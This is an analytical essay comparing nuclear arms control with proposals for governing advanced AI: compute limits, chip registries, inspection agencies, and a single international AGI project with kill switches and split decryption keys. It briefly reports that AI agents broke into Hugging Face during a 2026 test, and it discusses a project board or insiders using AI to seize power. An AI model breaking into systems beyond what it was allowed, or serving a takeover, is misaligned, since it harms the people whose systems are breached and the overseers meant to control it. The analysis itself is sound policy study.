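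The moral claim does not depend on these predictions. One answer is that people can reduce the harm from a practice without approving of it. A clinic that gives clean needles to drug users does not endorse heroin. The comparison works for safety measures, such as better locks on warheads or a telephone line between rival leaders. It is weaker for a treaty that gives some countries a special legal status for having the bomb, because they can use that status to defend keeping their weapons.

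The American Catholic bishops tried to accept deterrence without endorsing it permanently. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes their 1983 letter, which gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament. The bishops could withdraw their acceptance if disarmament did not follow, but they set no date for deciding whether to do so. In 2017, thirty-four years after the letter, Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons.

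Governments that regulate a weapon they hope to abolish could learn from that delay. They could state in the treaty that it creates no right to possess the weapon, as supporters of the prohibition treaty would wish, and set dates for the reductions they expect. They could also agree in advance on penalties for owners that miss those dates, such as losing technical help with their civilian programmes. Safety measures should continue regardless, because people living near the weapons would need them even more if disarmament failed.

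## Could states control advanced AI by treaty and inspection?

Many proposals for a treaty on advanced AI are modelled on the nuclear regime. Governments would agree on limits, an agency resembling the IAEA would check compliance, and countries that refused would lose access to specialised chips, much as countries without full safeguards generally cannot buy reactors and fuel. No such treaty exists. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore such an institution. The next day the American president rejected any international scheme to control AI.

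### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first attempts to control the bomb, military strategy, international institutions, and safety rules for domestic industry. The works mostly describe the same similarities: both technologies are dual-use, affect the balance of power and could cause harm on a global scale. They also describe the same main differences. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, it changes quickly, and private companies lead its development. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb.

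Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails. It provides concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which is adapted from nuclear deterrence. Under this idea, rivals would hold back from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because each could sabotage the other's data centres. The comparison also provides warnings. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Ambitious ideas are also easier to discuss when governments have already seriously considered something similar.

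These claims are modest, and the selection of works favours them, because Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case. Most of their writers presumably expected to find something in it. The review is a good guide to how scholars use the comparison, but it cannot show whether nuclear-style inspection of AI would work.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the 1946 plan is among the 43 works, point to two differences between early nuclear technology and AI that matter for a treaty. The first is that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while companies are developing AI. A treaty would have to bind those companies through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical firms. The second difference is harder to deal with. The strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau, so a country might always gain something by going slightly over the treaty's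 limit.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for AI policy in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon, and reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. They add that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as completely as fissile material, and that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They would rather rely on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies.

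This is a convincing case against treating AI in general like plutonium, but it is weaker against a treaty that covers only the few largest models. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its first builder a lasting advantage, which would make it more like the bomb, though in June 2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven. Supporters of a strict treaty usually want one because they think superintelligence is likely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will become, which cannot be determined from nuclear history.

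### Why proposals focus on chips

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The amount of computation this takes, called compute, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. It recommends limiting compute as an indirect way to limit danger. Regulators can calculate a model's compute before training begins, whereas tests of a finished model come late and can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

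Chips are also physical, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates their design and the Taiwanese company TSMC their production, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

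Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or laptops. These advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind, no matter how many it has stockpiled. Plutonium, by contrast, stays usable for decades.

Governments could track the chips through a registry of sales and transfers. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one. An inspector could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which would take longer if smugglers had moved the chip to another continent.

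Chips, like centrifuges, are not used up by the work they do. In this respect they differ from uranium, to which supporters of these controls often compare them. An inspector who counts chips can learn how much a country could train, but not what it has trained.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can detect secret activity from a few particles collected on a cloth. Chips emit no radiation, and a data centre that has trained a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one that has been serving customers. The largest sites are hard to hide, though. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. It would also need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022.

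The lower a treaty sets its limit on training compute, the harder violations are to detect. If an H100 chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, a developer would need about 23,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. According to Belfield, governments have tended to start extra scrutiny at around 10²⁶ FLOP. The strictest of the proposals below would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take only about 230 chips to reach in the same time. A building with 230 chips does not need its own power station and would be much easier to miss.

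Trained models, unlike nuclear material, can also be copied. Inspectors can check a store's accounts for missing plutonium, but this method would not reveal a stolen model, because copying its weights leaves the original untouched. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a thief may not need many of the chips that a treaty would control. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. A limit on training could stop new models, but it would not remove the copies people already have.

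A finished model can do harm without further training. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. Limits on training leave most uses of existing models unrestricted, so they would do little to prevent such incidents once a capable model exists.

Algorithms keep improving as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, and the developer in the earlier example would need fewer than 300 chips instead of 23,000. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's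 language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Uranium enrichment plants also shrank, but over decades. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly lower the compute limit, based on tests of how much less compute is needed to reach a given performance. This would keep the limit up to date, but each reduction would bring smaller groups of chips under control. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

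### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries. Belfield proposes an inspection agency and a separate agreement on chips. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

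| Proposal | What it limits | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI that falls below an agreed minimum standard | National regulators inspect companies, and an international organisation checks the regulators | Member states, by restricting trade in AI products and chips |
| Belfield | Large training runs that do not meet safety and security standards | National regulators and an International AI Agency | States that make chips, by withholding them |
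| Scher and colleagues | All new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that would make the limit ineffective | A coalition's inspectors, with the United States and China also making their own checks | The coalition, through sanctions and, if those fail, by disrupting the project |

Under the certification scheme, an International AI Organization would judge whether each country's regulators met the standard, and would normally leave those regulators to oversee companies. Trager and colleagues take the idea partly from aviation and shipping, and partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A member might also have to write these penalties into its own law to keep its certificate. The penalties would then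 apply by default, without the joint action governments usually need to punish a cheat, and governments would have to act together to prevent them.

Foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter a leading laboratory, which reduces the conflict between transparency and security. But the scheme relies on national regulators to be strict with companies that their own governments want to succeed. The penalty, a full import ban, may also be too large to be believable. As more firms use AI in ordinary work, such a ban would come close to ending trade with the country concerned, and few governments would do that to the United States or China.

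Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They expect limits on military AI to take longer, and think civilian rules could serve as practice. This is realistic, but the same data centre can train civilian or military models. A government could exempt a project by putting it under the defence ministry.

Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would promote a technology while guarding against its misuse. National regulators would assess large training runs before they started. The agency would monitor remotely at first, and inspectors would visit data centres later. Remote monitoring could involve, for example, sending randomly chosen chips a challenge that a chip busy with an undeclared run would be slow to answer. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT's export rules, only countries the agency had found compliant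 could buy advanced chips in large quantities.

This penalty would be easier to apply than Security Council sanctions, because only a few governments would have to agree. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the places that matter in the supply chain. Other countries may find the penalty hard to accept for the same reason, since American allies would decide who could train advanced models. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably have to begin without China. He concedes that critics could call this as unfair as the NPT, and that the controls would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. He replies that American export controls already cut China off, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. Chinese officials might doubt that offer, since the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran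 was keeping to its nuclear limits.

MIRI's draft is much stricter. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored site.

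At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden group of the permitted size would be of little use for banned training today. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would monitor them through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers.

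The coalition would also have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. They argue that a voluntary register would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips. But a complete register would show each government where the other's data centres are, which would help it sabotage them. Stalin had a similar reason to keep foreign surveyors away from Soviet uranium mines.

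In one way the bargain would be easier than in 1946. The United States then had the only bombs, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese AI company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused. A freeze would preserve a much smaller lead, and both countries could put their chips under monitoring at the same time. But Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. The superpowers shared such an idea about nuclear weapons before they agreed on the NPT.

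Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably prefer one of the milder schemes. The plan also depends on force as a last resort. If sanctions failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a forbidden project, which Scher and colleagues compare with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. The strikes on Iran are a recent example, and inspectors knew much less about the country's uranium afterwards.

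### The case against an IAEA for AI

An international inspection agency can tell governments what is happening, but it depends on them to act. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) bases this warning on the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the governing council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

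This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for the NPT, whose hardest cases have been countries such as Iran and North Korea. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. Wasil still thinks an agreement could be worthwhile if it lasted a few decades, because that would give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

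Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verification was practically impossible, because developers may keep their most advanced work secret and the technology has many users and can spread into all sorts of systems. He is probably right about the use of AI and about models that people have already copied. His argument is weaker for the largest training runs, because they need so many chips and so much power. Hatz cites work by Baker, who thinks governments could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Some of those methods, such as chips that enforce a limit on their own use, are not ready.

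Building an inspection agency also takes time. Belfield is encouraged by the gradual growth of the IAEA, which agreed on its model for full inspections about thirteen years after its founding. If algorithms improved threefold a year for thirteen years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million. An AI agency that developed at the IAEA's pace would be enforcing compute limits that had long been obsolete. To keep up, an agency would need authority to change its rules within months, which governments rarely give to an international body.

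Critics also doubt that governments agree enough about the danger to create such an agency. Belfield answers that independent tests of new models will supply evidence as the technology develops. This seems reasonable, but evidence of danger can also convince a government that the technology is too valuable to leave to its rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of the atomic bomb even after its use in 1945 had shown what it could do.

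Horowitz and Kahn's preferred alternative, international standards like those in aviation, has a different weakness. Aviation standards work well because no country gains when its airliners crash. Similar standards could help with AI products that nobody wants to fail, but they would do much less to restrain a government that believed it could gain a decisive advantage by training a larger model than its rivals.

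### The politics of 2026

Some pressure for international limits came from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By late September several American industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

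On 21 September, 22 leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed thresholds of capability. They proposed no penalties, so the institution would have less power than any of the three designs.

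According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), 26 countries supported the call for global oversight of AI by 25 September. The United States and China were not among them. Of the five places Belfield names as makers of advanced chips, only the Netherlands was on the original list of supporters.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that the Justice Department would watch the technology and that he would not stifle its growth. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had just asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that Guterres also wanted conditions for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and that Trump compared warnings about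 AI with what he considered false alarms about the climate.

The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre wanted governments to go further and exclude companies from their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements. Trager and colleagues' trade penalties would also require member states to restrict access to their markets. A large market such as the European Union could do this without American consent, but it would risk American retaliation and the loss of useful services.

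The American and Chinese governments preferred to deal with each other directly. Their presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May without signing anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they met again in Washington in late September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes plans to discuss how the two governments could notify each other of incidents, but no binding limits. Xi said publicly that AI should stay "under human control", while Trump intended to leave American regulation as it was.

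At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also agreed people should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but that neither government had explained how this would work. Inspectors would find this promise very hard to check, because the same software can recommend a strike or order one.

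Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw the United States and China as sharing a risk but still competing. A channel for reporting incidents suits that situation, because each government can benefit from a warning without revealing much or slowing its own development. Scher and colleagues would also begin with confidence-building measures and move to strict limits later. So far, neither government has publicly committed to the later steps.

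Britain hopes to bring more countries into an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told business leaders in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". On 30 November his office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over the group behind the September call because the United States and China are both members. But it normally works by consensus, so either could insist on weak wording.

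Of the three designs, certification could most easily start without the United States and China, and Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group if a wider agreement takes too long. The founders would mostly certify countries that do not train the largest models, and would have to use access to their markets to influence those that do. Belfield's chip agreement needs American support. The United States already withholds chips from China to protect its own lead, but it has shown no interest in letting an international agency decide who may buy them. MIRI's draft needs both governments from the start, and would require them to stop the training that each now sees as part of its competition with the other.

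## Could one international body develop advanced AI?

Some researchers would give the most advanced AI work to a single international body, much as the 1946 consultants wanted to do with uranium. A treaty with inspectors, by contrast, would leave rival developers in place and require each of them to hold back. Nobody has set up such an international body, and its supporters disagree about whether it should replace the existing developers or work alongside them.

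### The case for a monopoly

A company that spends six months testing a new model may lose customers to a rival that did not wait, and a government that orders the delay may help another country. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours more international cooperation on the last steps to AGI. New Savanna (2026) quotes him as saying that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. A developer with no close rivals could stop whenever it found a problem.

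LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals, describes two plans for a full monopoly. Daniel Dewey suggested a joint project with exclusive rights to hazardous AI work, modeled on the Baruch Plan, but admitted it might be politically impossible. Under Miotti's plan, a Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute limit, and the consortium would share a discovery only after showing it was safe.

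Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system of caps. Under caps, many countries and companies could legally run large projects, so inspectors would have to find out what each one was training. Under a monopoly, any large training run outside the international body would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

Somebody would still have to find secret projects. Hospitals, banks and software firms would need data centres to run the finished models, and the chips that run a model can also train one. The 1946 authority could have treated any national enrichment plant as a warning sign, but a national data centre full of AI chips would be normal. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that both a monopoly and a system of caps might require governments to track chips. They suggest that the international body could control the supply of advanced chips, which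 would make hidden projects harder to equip. But as algorithms improved, a hidden project would need fewer chips each year, just as it would under a treaty.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that the international body might get so far ahead that nobody would bother to challenge it. This could deter a government that wants military superiority, because a small secret project would not provide it and a monopoly would make a large one easier to spot. But it would not deter a group that wants to design a pathogen, since the group's model would be just as dangerous however good the international body's was. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest AI can help make such weapons, governments would need some form of global verification anyway.

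### Forethought's shares and votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, sets out an unusually detailed plan for such a body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The paper includes a plain-English draft treaty, though it describes the plan as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The project would aim to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence.

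The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of chips. Other countries could join later by buying equity, and large companies could also invest.

| Who holds the equity | Share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
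| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half split equally between countries, half by population |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23% | For sale in stages, with votes for countries only |

Votes would follow equity, so the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its goals, when to release it, which countries are in good standing, and any change to the treaty.

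If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52 per cent, would need nearly 15 percentage points of support from others to reach the two-thirds required for major decisions. But companies' shares carry no votes, and some shares might remain unsold. If countries bought none of the 23 per cent on sale, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes (52/77), just enough to take major decisions alone. A treaty could avoid this by counting the voteless shares in the total.

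The main text of Forethought's proposal has a better safeguard, because it also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would then need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty omits this condition, and anyone developing the treaty further would need to restore it.

### Training, profits and security

Members would agree not to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. To get approval, an outside developer would have to accept oversight and show that it was not giving its model the ability to do much AI research by itself. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

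Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends giving an international project a monopoly only on large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, such as cancer screening or forecasting. Since few companies can afford large training runs, the project could audit each of these companies repeatedly and place its own supervisors inside them. Companies that broke the rules could lose the right to train models, and their managers could go to prison.

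The boundary would be hard to draw, because a model that writes software well is both popular as a product and useful for AI research. Forethought compares the problem with fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. But courts usually judge fraud after it has happened, whereas the project would have to recognise a dangerous ability before anyone used it.

Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. A non-member could share in the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing if it showed that it had not exceeded the training limit without permission and had not attacked a member. It could also buy access to approved models and trade in AI products, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries that did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

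Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, the project would choose a curve whose height at zero is the secret decryption key, and give each of the nine founders one other point on it. With the right kind of curve, any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

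Dividing the decryption key protects weights in storage better than weights in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that seized the building while the model was running might be able to copy the weights or keep the model running. Preventing that would require secure chips as well.

### Could it prevent a dictatorship?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a research project could turn into a government. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeys. If AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board might control systems that could run most of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries. Whoever controlled the board would then in effect rule the world. The paper does not treat this outcome as certain, because it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project still needs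 from outsiders.

Forethought prefers several founding democracies to one because each would fear domination by the others and demand checks. Founders other than the United States could refuse to unlock the weights, and each founder would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The founders could also require that the AI not be loyal to any one country or person.

These checks would work best before the AI became very powerful. An American president who decided to seize the project could send troops to the American data centres and disconnect the kill switches. The other founders could shut down the half of the compute on their own soil, but the United States would keep its half. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might reject the kill switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

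The agreement would be temporary, like Intelsat's first one. Members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This would avoid deciding in advance how to govern a much-changed world. But five years could be a long time if AI were improving very quickly, and by then the country in control might have no reason to renegotiate. The smaller founders of an AGI project might lose their bargaining power, whereas America's partners in Intelsat could expect theirs to grow with time.

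The project would still be safer than an American government project with no foreign partners, because a would-be dictator would have to defeat more people. It is less clear that the project would be safer than several private companies under effective regulation.

### Why would the United States join?

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders split that cost in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion. The United States would also gain foreign researchers and secure priority access to chips. American leaders who worried about who would next hold the presidency might also value the project's checks on power.

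Allies could also make going alone less attractive to the United States. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project, as European countries did in aviation with Airbus. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. But Forethought's plan wastes some of this leverage by leaving Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips, out of the founding group. It does so because excluding Taiwan might make it easier for China to join.

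These threats would also endanger the allies. Belfield points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, and doubts that Britain or France could replace it. American leaders would probably share control only if they thought AGI was close enough to make sharing worthwhile, but not so close that they could build it alone before anyone stopped them. In September 2026 the American president was rejecting far weaker forms of international control.

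Companies would have mixed incentives to take part. The project would hire one or more of them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs larger than they could afford themselves. Companies it didn't hire could buy shares or build less dangerous models, but many would lose their main business.

So far, industry leaders have asked for milder measures. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. Semafor reports that the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. The companies would keep their own projects, so they would give up much less than under a monopoly. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that China would have no obvious reason to follow an American body.

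### CERN or the F-35?

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI", in which a growing group of countries and companies would pool their work in one civilian project. The members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist a foreign state. They would then agree on how to keep very capable AI safe, and only after that build it and distribute smaller versions around the world.

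His project would eventually lead the field, whereas a European proposal of the same name would add another competitor. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) responds to a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. EU countries would found it with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the institution would probably struggle to lead through scale. It would still give Europe research capacity and a more credible alternative if the United States refused to share control.

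Neither version can copy CERN very closely, because CERN publishes its results, while an AI project would have to protect its models from theft. Brundage would even consider dividing technical secrets among teams so that no one person could leak everything, though this might make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison. The United States led it with a private contractor, and allies received work and access according to what they paid. An AI version would start with one jointly funded training run and grow if it succeeded. Chipmakers would gradually give the project priority for their newest chips, and perhaps sell them only to the project for a time. Private developers would then have a strong reason to join, even without a ban on their own work. The project could license finished models to companies in the partner countries,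 much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to power stations.

Belfield ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely national project. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. The F-35's delays and cost overruns illustrate the concern about feasibility.

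| Design | Who decides | What happens to other developers | Who could remove the managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Countries, with 52% of equity for the United States | They need permission for training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Members could replace the company by a two-thirds vote |
| Brundage | A coalition accountable to humanity as a whole | They join or fall far behind | The project would replace leaders if an investigation required it |
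| Petropoulos and colleagues | Member countries, with advice from two expert boards | They carry on | Member countries, which keep ultimate control |
| Belfield | Mainly the US government, after consulting allies | They lose priority for the newest chips and may join | Mainly the US government, under the eye of Congress and the courts |

Requiring a two-thirds vote to replace the company would favour whichever company already held the contract. It could stay until its contract expired, even if members with 60 per cent of the votes wanted it replaced. The other countries could not dismiss it without the United States. Short contracts, with a fresh vote for each renewal, would be safer.

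Under Belfield's partnership, allies could complain or leave but would probably have no formal vote. The United States would hold the data centres, so leaving late would achieve little. Belfield cites a precedent in a footnote. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from the bomb programme after the war.

### What would China do?

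Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse. If China stopped training models above the limit, it could receive about 1 per cent of the profits from the reserved shares, based on its population. It could also buy shares, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on sale, it could not block a major decision alone.

According to Forethought, one attraction of the plan for American leaders is that it would entrench US "dominance in AI". Chinese leaders would see this too, and they would have to halt their largest projects first and rely on a promise that the American-led body would respect their sovereignty later. If the project succeeded, they might have no way to enforce that promise. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946 over the Baruch Plan.

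Belfield would exclude China from the project because of the risk of espionage. He thinks a rival could respond by accepting American dominance, negotiating, or threatening anything from sanctions to strikes on data centres. He hopes allied involvement would make negotiation easier, since the United States would struggle to hide a large training run or a planned surprise attack from its partners. The project could also give China some test results and perhaps admit inspectors. This would reassure China about secret American plans, but not about plans that all the allies supported.

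A joint Western project could end the race between American companies but intensify the one with China, which might speed up its own work in response. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that China could merge its companies' efforts, try harder to steal the Western model, or blockade Taiwan to stop the supply of chips.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a more balanced arrangement. Each major power would hold a digital key, and no large training run could start until all of them had used theirs. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to an international body's computers than to their own. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could attack them, so that each could stop the project by force. The arrangement would give China a real check, but it would also let either power halt the project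 over an unrelated dispute. It is also hard to reconcile with American leadership, which the other plans offer the United States in return for joining.

### Who would consent, and who would pay?

The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, but their governments would decide whether to build a technology that could endanger everyone else. India, Brazil and France would not be founders. A country of 50 million people would get about 0.06 per cent of the equity from the reserved shares, while a seat on the board would require more than 1 per cent of the investment.

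Forethought admits that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes. It also argues against a global democracy, reporting that 64 per cent of people in a 24-country survey thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. This is weak evidence for excluding people, because the survey did not cover who should control AI, and a constitution could limit what any majority did with it.

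The project would at first do poorly by Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy, which requires the continuing consent of democratic states. It could do better if it admitted every democracy that met published conditions and let outsiders examine its safety tests. The European plan needs less justification because it would not forbid anyone else to develop AI.

Brundage argues that because everyone would bear the risks of superhuman AI, everyone deserves a share of the benefits in return. The principle is sound, but while a share of the profits can compensate people for lost income, it can't compensate them for a catastrophe that kills them. It therefore gives people much less reason to accept a project they think is reckless than one they think is safe.

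Forethought's penalty for countries outside the agreement, like the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, could cut off most of a country's trade. Most of the people it hurt would have had no part in their government's decision to train a large model. The project could at least exempt medicine and other essential services.

### Would one project be safer than several?

A single project would have fewer sites to protect and more money for security. If thieves had a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model from each of five companies, and each theft were independent of the others, they would have about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One well-protected project might face a much lower risk. But a foreign government would try harder to steal from it, and a successful theft would give that government the most advanced model in the world.

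The 2024 Forethought note treats people inside the project as an even greater concern. Someone could secretly train the AI to serve a particular leader, and there would be fewer independent experts to notice. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, so its owners could keep abilities that nobody else had. Rival companies test and criticise each other's products partly out of self-interest. A single project can write rules to replace that pressure, but can ignore them once it has enough power.

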